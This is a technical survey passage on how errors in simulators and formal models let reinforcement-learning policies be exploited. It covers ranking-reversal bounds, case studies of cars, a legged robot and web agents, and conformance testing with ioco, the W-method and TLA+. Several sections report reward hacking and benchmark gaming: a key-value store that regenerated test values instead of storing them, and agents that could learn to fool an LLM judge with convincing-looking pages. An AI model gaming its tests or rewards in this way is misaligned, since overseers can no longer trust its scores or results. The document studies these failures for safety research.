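No better formula in H and δ is possible, because some systems reach this one exactly. For example, suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks. In the model, button A is harmless and each press of button B has a 1% chance of breaking the machine for good. In reality, B is harmless and A carries the 1% risk. With H = 100, always pressing A earns 100 in the model and about 50 in reality, while always pressing B earns about 50 in the model and 100 in reality. Each prediction is off by at most one percentage point, yet the agent picks the wrong button and loses half the reward. Dann and colleagues conclude from Lobel and Parr's result that progress has to come from how simulators are trained, for instance against a policy that seeks out their errors.

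### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order and both gaps are larger than ε. The simulation lemma limits ε. The two gaps add up to more than 2ε, and their sum equals the model's error on one policy plus its error on the other. If the lemma allows each error to be at most B, then ε must be smaller than B. The largest reversal that the theory cannot exclude is therefore

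ε = δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1))

The machine with two buttons reaches this value too. As a share of the maximum reward H, it comes to:

| Effective horizon | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 100 steps | 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 steps | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |

A horizon of 100 steps is ten seconds for a car that acts ten times a second. Over that horizon, a model with a worst error of one percentage point allows reversals of about 50 out of 100, and a model ten times as accurate still allows about 9. This share depends only on δ(H − 1), which is roughly the number of times the model can be expected to go wrong within the horizon, and it reaches one half when that number is one.

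Engineers can also fix the reversal they are willing to tolerate and solve for the horizon:

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

This is the safe horizon, the length up to which two policies cannot be ranked in opposite orders by the model and reality with a gap of more than ε in each. For a tolerance of 5, it is 73 steps if δ is 0.001 and 25 steps if δ is 0.01. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep H below √(ε/δ). Under this rule, doubling the horizon requires a model with a quarter of the error. Shortening the horizon is therefore a possible remedy.

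The discount factor gives some weight to steps far beyond the hundredth. For an undiscounted task that ends after exactly 100 steps, Lobel and Parr's version of the bound is lower, at about 37 with δ = 0.01 and about 5 with δ = 0.001.

These figures grow in proportion to the range of the rewards, which makes them less reassuring than they look. If an ordinary step earns up to 1 and a crash earns −1,000, the range is 1,001 units. The model that allowed a reversal of 9 now allows one of about 9,000, although the car can never earn more than 100 by driving well. The guarantee is then too weak to ensure that the model ranks a safe policy above one that crashes.

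ε also does not cap the loss from using the policy that ranks highest in the model. A reversal counts only if the gaps in the model and in reality both exceed ε. The model might rate π′ very slightly above π when π is actually better by 15. With ε = 9, this would not count as a reversal, even though the agent loses 15 by using π′. Lobel and Parr bound that loss separately, at twice the error on a single policy, which comes to about 18 with H = 100 and δ = 0.001.

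### The worst error, not the average

In the theorems, δ is the model's largest error over all states and actions, including those the recorded data never reached, so the average error on that data can underestimate it. Suppose a driving model is perfect except on one icy bend, where it is completely wrong, and the test drives spend a thousandth of their time there. The average error is 0.001, but δ is 1, and the formula then allows reversals of 99 out of 100.

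A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the model's error over the states and actions that a given policy visits when it runs in the model. A policy that spends half its time on the icy bend has an average error of about 0.5, regardless of the error measured in the test drives.

Worst-case δ is also a poor measure for ordinary physics. Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s and the agent brakes for a tenth of a second. The model, with a braking strength of 6, predicts exactly 19.4 m/s, but the actual speed on the wet road is 19.6 m/s. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that total variation is 1 whenever two predictions do not overlap, however close together they are. So δ would be 1 here, and it would still be 1 if the model had predicted 19.599 m/s. Random noise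 makes the predictions overlap, but if both speeds had normally distributed noise, its standard deviation would have to be about 8 m/s to bring δ down to 0.01.

Asadi and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the predicted outcomes to match the real ones. For the car's speed, this distance is 0.2 m/s per step and grows to at most 2 m/s after a second of braking. Their bound on the total reward requires the reward to change gradually from one state to the next, but a penalty for crossing a line jumps from zero to its full size within a millimetre. So although the Wasserstein distance is a better measure of physical error, it gives no guarantee for the rewards that matter most for safety unless the designers make the penalty increase gradually.

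### How far the results reach

The formulas say how bad a reversal could be, and actual reversals can be much smaller. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the two for its three-state example, with a horizon of 10 steps:

| Wrong model | δ | Largest actual reversal | Largest the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking as the true model | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Exploitable, first case | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
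| Exploitable, second case | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The least accurate of the three models has a far smaller reversal than the second-least accurate, so δ alone predicts the damage poorly. The comparison covers only a few tiny models and the policies with a single θ.

The existence of a reversed pair also doesn't mean that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because their definition of reward hacking also counts complex behaviour that scores badly on the written reward and well on the intended one, which an agent is unlikely to come across. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, call exploitation essentially unavoidable for imperfect models, but add that in practice it is concentrated where a learned model is most uncertain. A hand-written formal model usually has no such measure of its own uncertainty.

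The proofs of inevitability and of the safe horizon assume a finite number of states and actions and an agent that sees the full state. A real car's speed and position vary continuously, and the agent may not see its brake temperature. The theory also requires a probability for every outcome. A formal model that allows any braking strength from 4 to 6 assigns no probabilities to those values, so the results apply to a simulator built from the model rather than to the model itself.

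Many formal specifications have no time limit, which raises a further difficulty. The toy proof about the car concluded that its position stays positive after any number of rounds. Suppose the model rules out crashes, but in reality each round carries a one-in-a-million chance of one. At ten rounds a second, the real chance of no crash falls to 37% after 28 hours of driving and keeps falling towards zero, while in the model it stays at 100%. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that for such specifications, including "always" and "eventually", no learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a finite number of trials in an unknown environment. A specification with a deadline avoids the problem. Over the next 1,000 rounds, the same car has a 99.9% chance of not crashing, so the model is wrong by only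 a tenth of a percentage point.

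## What has been observed when policies leave the model?

The theory limits how bad a reversal can be, but only experiments can show whether training finds one. For a formal model, a complete demonstration would need an agent that trained on the model, a proof about that same model, a trial on the real system, and evidence that training preferred the failing policy because of an error in the model. Studies of a racing car, a motorway car, a walking robot and two kinds of software each supply some of these parts:

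| Agent | What it trained in | What researchers proved or checked | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | A hand-written formal model | Seven of twelve controllers, within that model | A real car in a hallway |
| Motorway car | A hand-built traffic simulator | A separate formal model, and two networks against it | The formal model and further simulation |
| Walking robot | Learned simulators | Prediction accuracy, with no proof | A hand-built physics simulator |
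| Key-value store | A benchmark with fixed tests | Test results, with no proof | What real clients store |
| Web agent | Websites written by a language model | Whether the sites worked, with no proof | Other simulated websites |

### A racing car that trained on the verified model

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to steer a real one-tenth-scale car along hallways with right-angle turns. The car runs at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second. Its LiDAR uses laser light to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction. Ten times a second, a network takes 21 of these distances as input and outputs a steering angle.

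The formal model describes the car's motion with standard equations for a vehicle with front steering, using constants that the researchers fitted to the real car. It calculates the LiDAR readings from the car's position and heading, which determine how far each ray travels before it meets a wall. The networks were trained in the same model that the verifier used, so this study avoids the mismatch between simulator and formal model that affected the motorway exercise. An agent received a reward of 10 for each step without a crash, a penalty of 100 for hitting a wall, and a small penalty for steering sharply on the straights.

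Ivanov and colleagues used a verification tool, Verisig, to try to prove that a car starting anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take the first turn. Verisig cut the strip into thin slices and calculated, for each slice, a region containing every position the car could reach. It proved the property for seven of the twelve networks that they later drove. Verisig ran out of time on four of the others and crashed on one, so the property may or may not hold for those five.

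Each network then steered the real car for ten runs in each of two settings. The hallway had the dimensions of the model, but it also had reflective surfaces, which the model left out. When a ray bounces off such a surface, the sensor reports open space where there is a wall. Ivanov and colleagues first covered most of these surfaces and later drove in the hallway as it was. Adding up their results gives:

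| Networks | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Five verified, trained with TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Two verified, trained with DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

(DDPG and TD3 are two training algorithms for continuous actions such as steering. TD3 is a later variant, designed to make training more stable.)

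With the surfaces covered, about nine runs in ten were safe whether or not the network had passed verification. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour in this setting. Their counts support the weaker claim that the model describes the covered hallway well. Passing verification made no visible difference, perhaps because the five unverified networks were also safe in the model but Verisig couldn't prove it. The crashes that still occurred came from LiDAR faults that the covering had not removed.

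In the unmodified hallway, the verified networks crashed in 23 of 70 runs, although the theorem about them remained true. Nearly all of the additional crashes came from the two DDPG networks.

It is unclear whether this was exploitation, because Ivanov and colleagues drove only finished networks, so we cannot compare modelled and real rewards across successive copies. They did test the suspected error by making five rays fail at random near the turn in simulation. Four of the networks were then safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. On the real car, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of 10, so the missing rays account for the crashes fairly well. Retraining with the fault included could show whether the fragile behaviour disappears, but neither algorithm produced a controller that could cope with the missing rays.

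There is also no sign that relying heavily on a single ray raised a network's reward. It did no harm in the model, where rays never fail, but the TD3 networks drove safely there too, without this weakness. This looks more like an ordinary transfer failure, similar to that of the car whose camera could not detect the line through glare, than like reward exploitation. Training rewards for the twelve networks, if published, might change that reading.

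Verisig proved all seven networks safe, but the model still showed signs of a problem. Slices 0.5 centimetres wide were enough for the five TD3 networks, while the two DDPG networks needed slices of 0.2 centimetres. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network which needs thinner slices may be less robust to small changes in its inputs, and a simulation of one of the DDPG networks showed very different paths from nearby starting points.

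### Putting the reflections into the model

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) returned to the same car and tried to repair the model with data. They took 115 recorded runs from the earlier experiments, estimated where the car had been at each moment, and calculated what the LiDAR should have measured there. They counted a ray as faulty if its reading differed greatly from the calculated value. They then trained a neural network to predict which rays would fail in a given position, and the repaired model set those rays to their maximum range.

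A second network, the denoiser, learned to turn a faulty scan back into a clean one, so that an old controller could work without retraining. Waite and colleagues proved that one of the TD3 controllers takes the turn safely under the learned faults when it receives scans cleaned by the denoiser. The proof covers a starting strip as wide as the earlier one, which Verisig had to divide into 8,236 pieces.

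How good is the repaired model? Without the denoiser, four of the old controllers had been safe in 80%, 90%, 90% and 0% of their real runs. In the version of the model that the proof used, they were safe in 88%, 92%, 98% and 29%. (Waite and colleagues describe all four as already verified, but in the 2019 results Verisig had not finished on the first and last of them.)

The fault model's predictions are close to the real results for three controllers but too optimistic for the worst one. With only ten real runs per controller, differences of a few percentage points mean little. But the worst controller crashed in all ten runs, which would happen only about 3% of the time if it really had the predicted 29% chance of a safe run. Waite and colleagues trained five versions of the fault model, of different sizes, and all five predictions for this controller fell between 27% and 32%. Training could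 exploit this kind of optimistic error about a bad controller.

Fitting the training scans better did not reliably make the safe shares more accurate. The largest version classified every ray correctly in all the training scans, and its safe shares were off by an average of 15 percentage points across the four controllers. The smallest did so in 61% of the scans, and its safe shares were off by 14 points. All five versions were trained and evaluated on the same runs because there were too few to set any aside.

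Waite and colleagues trained no new controllers in the repaired model and reported no new runs on the real car. So their work doesn't take the retraining test further than Ivanov and colleagues did, and nobody has checked the new theorem against the car's behavior in the hallway.

Among these studies, only the racing car had agents that learned from reward in the same formal model that the proof was about and then controlled hardware, so it is a weak basis for any general claim. None of these studies shows that reinforcement learning on a verified model has ever selected a policy because of an error in that model and that the policy then failed in reality. They also give no reason to think that a proof protects against this. The other cases provide stronger evidence about what training selects, but their models come with no proof.

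### Two motorway networks and a theorem they did not satisfy

In the motorway exercise, the formal model and the training simulator were separate. Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to direct braking and then trained a network that performed flawlessly in it. They then ran a checker on the network to list every region of inputs where its action breaks the proved safety condition. For traffic with one other car, the checker took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 such regions.

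To test whether regions of unsafe inputs could lead to crashes, Prebet and colleagues started simulations from a representative point in each region. The simulations produced 538 crashes with the simulator's ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front braked as hard as possible. Timely braking would have avoided all 538 crashes in ordinary traffic. These figures don't measure how often the network would crash on a normal drive, because the checker picked starting points where the network acts badly.

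In a second experiment, Prebet and colleagues sampled 1,000 starting points from which a good controller can always avoid a collision. They let the front car brake hard and gave the controlled car only the weakest brakes that the specification allows. The network crashed the car in 996 of the 1,000 runs, and its average reward was 5.44, compared with 17.63 in ordinary traffic.

They trace the failure to three ways in which the simulator was narrower than the formal model. Its other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula physicists devised to study traffic jams, which rarely produces an emergency stop. The simulator also seems to start its runs from a small part of the possible situations. Finally, it always gives the car its full braking force, although the specification guarantees only a weaker one. This repeats the mistake of the programmer who picks a braking strength of 6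 when the proof allows anything from 4 to 6.

Not all of these crashes can be exploitation, because the 538 happened in the training simulator itself, with the traffic it normally produces. The simulator correctly registered these crashes, so an agent that had met those situations in training could have learned from them. More likely, training seldom included them. Ordinary testing missed the problem too, so this is an evaluation gap.

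The crashes behind a braking car are better candidates, since an agent trained in a simulator where nobody brakes hard has no reason to keep its distance. Prebet and colleagues tried to fix this by training a new network in which other cars began an emergency stop with a probability of 15% in each control round, and 80% of the starting points lay in the region where safety is achievable. The new network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car, and its average reward was 16.08.

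This result fits the explanation that the missing emergency stops caused the late braking. However, the second network was also smaller, was trained for longer, and had a known, fixed braking force in both training and the test. The experiment therefore shows that the changes helped in combination, but not which of them were responsible.

There is also some evidence that the first network gained little reward from driving unsafely. Prebet and colleagues ran it with two kinds of shield. One replaced any action not proved safe with a fallback, and the other chose the action the network ranked highest among those proved safe. With the second shield, the network matched the best reward in both settings and never crashed. If following too closely had increased its reward in ordinary traffic, blocking that behaviour should have reduced its reward there. It seems more likely that the network had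 never learned what to do when the car in front stops than that it had found an error that increased its reward.

The repaired network still failed the formal check. With up to five cars on the road, the checker returned 11,059 regions, and simulations based on them produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. The drop from 14,917 regions is not evidence of progress, because the two checks covered different traffic and different networks. The more useful comparison is with the 1,000 random runs, which had no crashes. Those runs put the crash rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, for starting points drawn in the same way. That result is compatible with thousands of dangerous situations that such a draw rarely hits, and a policy that drifts towards them, or an unusual day's traffic, could hit them more often.

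When the simulator and the formal model disagreed, Prebet and colleagues always blamed the simulator, because the exercise came with a written specification and their model followed it. They acknowledge that this will not always be justified. For example, the simulator's original "brake" action only lowered a target speed, and they could have kept it and built a different formal model around the simulator. The study used no real cars, so it measures a gap between two descriptions of driving. It shows that a network can look perfect in one and fail in the other, but not which description is closer to real motorway driving.

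### A walking robot that almost never fell in its simulator

Singh audited a published learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The original team had released the trained simulator with ten recordings of walking, 200 seconds in all. Singh rebuilt the simulator from these recordings and trained policies in it with the team's own code, running 4,096 simulated robots at once.

The test ran in a physics simulator that Singh had written by hand and adjusted to match the recordings. A bad test could make any policy fall, so Singh first ran the original team's finished policy in the simulator. That policy fell in one of 80 episodes, so it was possible to pass the test.

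In the rebuilt simulators, at most one of 512 episodes (0.2%) ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes of the physics test.

Singh also gave the rebuilt simulators the true history of a robot that was about to fall in the physics test, and they predicted the fall within the next 0.2 seconds in between 0% and 12% of cases. They had learned from recordings that contained no falls. Unlike the missing LiDAR rays, this failure to predict falls directly favours some policies over others, because a policy that would topple a real robot keeps collecting reward as if the robot were upright, while one that walks well gains nothing. Together with the high predicted returns and the failed policies' distance from the recordings, this makes a good case for Singh's interpretation that reinforcement learning found the region where the simulator was wrong in the policy's favour.

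The evidence is incomplete because the published returns for the falling and walking policies come from different simulators, so they don't show that any one simulator ranked a falling policy above a walking one. In another of Singh's tests, the original team's policy followed its commands badly inside the simulators that Singh had trained from scratch, although it followed them well in the physics test. So those simulators underrated a good policy, and at least the first rebuilt ones also overrated bad ones.

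A variant of the experiment shows that a policy can fail the physics test without having exploited the model. Singh rebuilt the simulator with five prediction networks instead of one and penalized the agent wherever their predictions disagreed. One policy trained this way stood still, and another fell in every physics episode, just like the earlier ones. But the new simulator had also predicted a fall by about the 17th step of every episode. Training had failed to find a policy that worked even in the model, so there was no false success to explain. Someone who saw only the physics test could not have distinguished this failure from the earlier ones.

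Singh then tried to improve the original team's own version of the simulator, whose policies already walked moderately well. Those policies scored about 0.6 on a scale where the team's finished policy scores 0.94 and standing still scores 0.07. Singh trained this simulator further on data from the physics test, in small steps, and produced 18 altered copies. Every copy predicted the test physics better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but policies from 13 of the 18 failed to walk.

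Even a tiny change could make the simulator unfit for training policies, and 20 training steps at the original learning rate were enough. Choosing the three best simulators by either one-step or eight-step accuracy would have selected only ones that produced failing policies.

In this repair test, the policies got worse even though the model moved closer to the system by the usual measure. This doesn't show that the policies were exploiting the altered copies, and Singh says the cause is unknown. The copies' internal predictions may have disagreed more with each other, so that the penalty for disagreement made walking harder to learn. That would be a fault in the reward during training, and it wouldn't require the agent to gain reward from a false prediction.

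These results cover one robot with one gait and include no hardware tests. Singh's 2017 laptop also limited how long the policies could train, and even the better ones in the main comparison fell in 31% to 45% of episodes. But the policies trained in the rebuilt simulators fell in every episode, and limited training does not explain why those simulators predicted almost no falls for them.

### A store that did not store

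Krentsel and colleagues describe the clearest example of a program that won because of an error in its test environment. The winning version of a key-value store regenerated the benchmark's values from a seed.

Engineers can find the source of the sixfold gain in throughput by reading the program, without consulting reward curves. The trick cannot work with arbitrary values, because no short seed can reproduce data that have no pattern. The benchmark therefore failed to detect the defect and gave the defective version a high score because of it.

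To repair the model, Krentsel and colleagues recommend unpredictable test values, a written requirement to preserve whatever clients supply, and possibly a monitor that compares returned values with the originals. They do not report rerunning the optimiser with these changes. Unpredictable values would remove this shortcut, but an optimiser might find another, such as keeping the values only until the benchmark ends.

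Nobody had proved anything about the store, and whether a proof would have helped would have depended on how much the formal model allowed, as with the range of braking strengths. If the model had allowed clients to send any value, the attempt to prove that each value comes back intact would have failed and exposed the shortcut. If the model had contained only the benchmark's predictable values, the proof would have succeeded, because the store always returned those correctly. Krentsel and colleagues think a human expert would probably have rejected the design on sight.

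When software is wrongly accepted, it is often less clear whether an agent exploited the tests. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems from which reviewers had already removed vague tasks and faulty tests. Of the solutions that the benchmark counted as correct, 7.8% failed the original developers' own tests. Some of those programs may have passed by luck. Without evidence that the weak tests led a search to favour them, Krentsel and colleagues classify them as false acceptances and leave open whether any agent exploited the benchmark. Agents have also benefited when people wrongly assumed that a test environment was isolated.

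### Training agents on generated websites

Language models can now write whole websites for other agents to practise on, which is much cheaper than building them by hand. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 such sites, covering shops, banks, schools and similar services, with 6,842 tasks such as placing an order. The sites had an average of 12.4 defects each, and a search for sequences of clicks and entries that would complete the tasks succeeded for only 48.6% of them.

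Zhang and colleagues then checked and repaired the sites before training. They used fixed rules to find broken links and invalid database entries, four reviewers built on the language model GPT-4 to find subtler faults, and the search to find at least one way to complete each task. They call the resulting sites "verified", but testing and review do not prove that a site behaves correctly in every case. After the repairs, the search succeeded for 94.8% of tasks. That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the repairs targeted exactly what the search measures. The success rate of people who tried the tasks is a more independent measure, and it rose from 36.9% to 91.4%.

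The agent was a small network, with fewer than ten million adjustable numbers, that chose among the available clicks and text entries. After training, Zhang and colleagues tested it on three existing benchmarks with simulated web pages:

| Training | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only for finishing | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
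| Repaired sites, reward for progress too | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

Each figure has a margin of error of two to three percentage points, so the first gain on WebArena could be due to chance, but the other gains are larger than the margin. Training agents on working sites improves their performance, even on pages they have never seen.

This is good evidence that errors in a training environment matter, but most of the errors had the opposite effect to those agents exploit. A missing "submit" button makes a task impossible, so a policy that would succeed on a working site gets no reward. In the earlier formula, e(π) is negative for good policies, whereas exploitation requires it to be positive for bad ones. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the damage by putting defects back into repaired sites. Faults that made tasks impossible were less common than cosmetic ones in the original sites, but reduced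 the trained agents' success the most.

A site could have the opposite fault and accept an order it should refuse. This could happen because a language model also determined how the database should change when an agent pressed an important button. A checking step rejected changes that broke the site's rules. Without it, the share of changes that broke those rules rose from 2.8% to 14.3%, and agents trained on the unchecked sites succeeded in 48.1% of tasks on new sites instead of 58.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to unreliable rewards. The success rate alone does not show whether some agents had also learned to seek out invalid changes that were rewarded.

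Agents could also exploit the reward for partial progress. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of calculating it on runs by partly trained agents. The first counted visible activity such as clicks and filled-in fields, the second used a language model to judge the page, and the third queried the site's database. The first two gave high scores to many runs that failed. The language model often scored runs too highly when the page looked right but the hidden records behind it were wrong. An agent rewarded this way could learn to produce convincing pages, which would be reward hacking even if the site worked perfectly. Because the comparison only scored existing runs, it did not test whether agents would learn to do this.

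## How are discrete models tested against the systems they describe?

In most of these studies, researchers learned of a gap between the model and the real system because a policy failed. Testers can look for such gaps directly through conformance testing, in which they run the real system and check whether the model allows the behavior they observe. Conformance is easiest to define for discrete systems, such as vending machines, network protocols and databases, which move between separate states in separate steps.

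### Input-output conformance

The best-known definition of conformance is input-output conformance, or ioco, from Tretmans's 1996 *Test Generation with Inputs, Outputs, and Quiescence*. The model, which testers usually call the specification, consists of states joined by labelled steps. Each label is either an input from the tester or an output from the system. A trace is a sequence of labels that an observer could record.

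If the system will produce no more output until it gets another input, the observer records this silence as an output, written δ. *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing* (2016) explains that without this rule, a system that never produced any output would pass every test.

Write "S after t" for the states that the model S may be in once trace t has occurred, and out(…) for all the outputs, including silence, that are possible in those states. The real system I conforms to S if, for every trace t of the model,

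out(I after t) ⊆ out(S after t)

After any sequence of events the model allows, the real system's next output must be one the model allows at that point.

Suppose the model describes a drinks machine that waits in silence for a coin, serves either coffee or tea, and then waits for the next coin. Three real machines compare with it as follows:

| Real machine | After this trace | It produces | The model permits | Result |
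|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always serves coffee | coin | coffee | coffee or tea | Conforms |
| B runs out of cups after one sale and keeps the next coin | coin, coffee, coin | silence | coffee or tea | Fails |
| C works like A, but also has a button that gives free coffee | button | coffee | (the model has no such trace) | Conforms |

Machine A conforms even though it never serves tea, because ioco lets a real system leave out behaviour that the model allows. Machine B fails because it produces no output. Machine C conforms because the definition covers only traces of the model, and the model contains no button.

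Exact agreement of this kind is reasonable to require of a drinks machine but not of a car. Mohaqeqi and Mousavi (2016), in *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata*, call exact agreement infeasible for physical systems and allow limited deviations instead, as the next section explains.

### What conformance protects

If every run of the real system is also a run of the model, a safety proof about the model also covers the real system. Suppose engineers have proved that a modelled drinks machine never serves two drinks for one coin. The real machine can't do so either, because it does nothing that the model rules out. It would not be enough for every run of the model to be a run of the real machine, because the real machine could do everything the model allows and still sometimes serve two drinks for one coin.

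Conformance does not protect the reward in the same way, because ioco does not restrict how often each permitted output occurs. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for a coffee and 5 for a tea, and its simulator serves them equally often. A purchase earns 3 on average, so the agent learns to choose the machine over a kiosk that always sells a drink worth 2. Machine A conforms to the model but always serves coffee, so the agent earns only 1 per purchase. As with the simulated drivers who always gave way, the agent has learned to exploit how the simulator chooses among the outcomes the model allows.

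The button on machine C is a more serious problem because it also affects safety. *Time for Quiescence* (Brandán Briones, 2025) states that ioco requires the real system to accept every input in every state. The model doesn't have to, and where it omits an input, the builder can make the system respond in any way. This is convenient for engineers whose model is unfinished, but an agent that can reach the button may press it, and the model doesn't specify what happens then.

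The model does not specify what the simulator should do when the agent presses the button, so the programmer has to decide. If the programmer treats every input as a coin, the agent learns to press the button instead of paying. A real machine could ignore the button or jam, and either behavior would conform to the model.

Engineers can close this gap by extending the model until it accepts every input in every state. If they do not know what the button does, they can let the model allow any behavior after a press. *Talking quiescence* (2012) points out that ioco then amounts to trace containment. The extension rightly makes safety proofs harder, because engineers can no longer prove a policy safe unless they find out what the button does or stop the policy from pressing it.

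The theory also assumes that some model of the right kind, though unknown, describes the real system adequately, which *Decomposability in Input Output Conformance Testing* (2013) calls the testing hypothesis. A coin slot that sometimes refuses coins breaks the rule about accepting inputs. Silence is also hard to test in practice, since nobody can wait forever to see whether a drink will come. The tester has to set a time limit, so a slow machine may look like a broken one.

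### How much can a finite number of tests prove?

Tretmans gave an algorithm that derives tests from a model and proved that the tests are sound (a conforming system never fails one) and exhaustive (every non-conforming system fails at least one). An exhaustive set of tests is usually infinite, because a fault can appear after any amount of correct behaviour. A drinks machine, for example, could work for a million sales and then fail on the next. *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco* (2014) shows that a finite set can be enough, but only if the tester fixes in advance which faulty systems are possible and makes some further assumptions.

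The classic result of this kind is the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed separately in the 1970s. It applies to deterministic machines, in which each input leads to exactly one output and one next state, and it requires a tester who can reset the machine. The tester assumes that the real system has at most k more states than the model. In the notation of *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024), the tests are

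T = P · I^(≤k+1) · W

Each test has three parts. The first is an input sequence from P, a set that contains a sequence leading to each of the model's states. The second is any sequence of up to k + 1 inputs. The third is a sequence from W, a set of input sequences whose outputs distinguish the model's states. If the real system passes all the tests and the assumption about its size is correct, it behaves exactly like the model on every input sequence.

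For example, a two-state drinks machine accepts a coin and ignores the button while it is waiting. Once someone has paid, it returns any further coins, and when the button is pressed it dispenses a coffee and goes back to waiting. P contains the empty sequence, which leaves the machine waiting, and a single coin, which moves it to the paid state. W contains only the button press, which produces coffee in the paid state and nothing in the waiting state.

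With k = 0, the formula gives six sequences. After removing a duplicate and those that are only the beginning of another, three tests remain:

- Button, button: pressing without paying produces nothing and changes nothing.
- Coin, coin, button: the second coin comes back, and the first still buys a coffee.
- Coin, button, button: one coin buys one coffee and no more.

These three tests, with eight inputs in all, prove that any two-state machine that passes them is equivalent to the model. Allowing for more hidden states makes the set grow quickly. For this machine there are 3 × 2ᵏ tests:

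| Extra states allowed | Tests | Inputs in total | Time at 1,000 inputs a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | Under a second |
| 10 | 3,072 | 38,912 | 39 seconds |
| 20 | 3.1 million | 71 million | 20 hours |
| 30 | 3.2 billion | 105 billion | 3.3 years |

*Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives the general worst case. For a model with n states and p inputs, and a real system with at most m states, the length of the test suite is of the order of

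p^(m−n+1) · n³

The number of extra states matters much more than the size of the model. With ten possible inputs, each extra state makes the worst case ten times as large.

The proof holds only if the assumed m is correct, and the same source says that m is hard to estimate. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the system. That uncertainty can be enormous for software, since a single 64-bit counter has about 18 billion billion possible values.

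Suppose the real drinks machine counts its sales and serves nothing on every tenth one. It has 20 states, 18 more than the model, and the fault takes 20 inputs to appear. A tester who allows for 10 extra states runs 3,072 tests, none longer than 13 inputs. All of them pass, so the tester wrongly concludes that the machine matches the model.

Newer theorems give stronger guarantees for the same tests. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) and *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) replace the limit on the number of states with a limit on depth. Every state of the real system must lie within k inputs of a state that the sequences in P reach. A system that meets this condition can have exponentially more states than the model. This helps with systems that have many states close to the start, but not with the machine that counts to ten, because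 one of its states is 18 inputs away.

Random testing needs no assumption about hidden states, but its guarantee is weaker. If N random tests all pass, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in N later tests drawn the same way would fail. Random testing may find a fault sooner than the W-method does. Someone who presses the button and inserts coins at random completes a sale about every four inputs, and so would find the missing tenth coffee after about 40 inputs.

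Suppose instead that the machine gives a free coffee if the first 20 inputs after a reset match a hidden service code. A random test of 20 inputs has about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the code, and a million such tests would still miss it 39% of the time. The 3.1 million tests for 20 extra states are certain to find it. The random tester's estimate of the failure rate would be correct, but it would be of little use for predicting how often a trained policy triggers the failure, because the policy does not choose its inputs at random.

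### Checking running software against TLA+ models

Software companies write formal models of the protocols that are hardest to get right in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its variables and the steps that may change them. They verify these models with a model checker called TLC, but they still have to check that the program matches the model.

*Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) describes two ways to test a model against a program. In trace checking, engineers log the program's state changes as it runs and use the model checker TLC to check that the model allows the recorded sequence. In test generation, they take runs from the model and check that the program can follow them. A safety proof about the model carries over to the program only if the model allows everything the program can do, and trace checking tests this condition. For a deterministic program, the two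 methods test nearly the same thing, because the program has only one response to each sequence of inputs.

Ioco testing uses only a system's inputs and outputs, whereas trace checking requires access to the code. Even with that access, a log rarely records every variable in the model. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) uses TLC to fill in the missing values and accepts a log if at least one run of the model fits it. An incomplete log can therefore pass when it should fail, and a log that records only the number of steps will fit almost any model.

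Cirstea and colleagues tried the method on several distributed programs, and in every case it found runs that the model did not allow. In one protocol, a manager commits a transaction once every participant has reported that it is ready. If the manager is programmed simply to count reports, a participant that resends its report because the reply was slow is counted twice, and the manager may commit too early. Trace checking reliably caught this error.

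Other mismatches came from the model. In one program, a node could send a message to itself, which the model forbade. The program was not necessarily wrong, and the engineers could change either the program or the model. For an agent trained in the model, such a mismatch may be a model gap whichever one is at fault, because the agent's training did not include what the program actually does.

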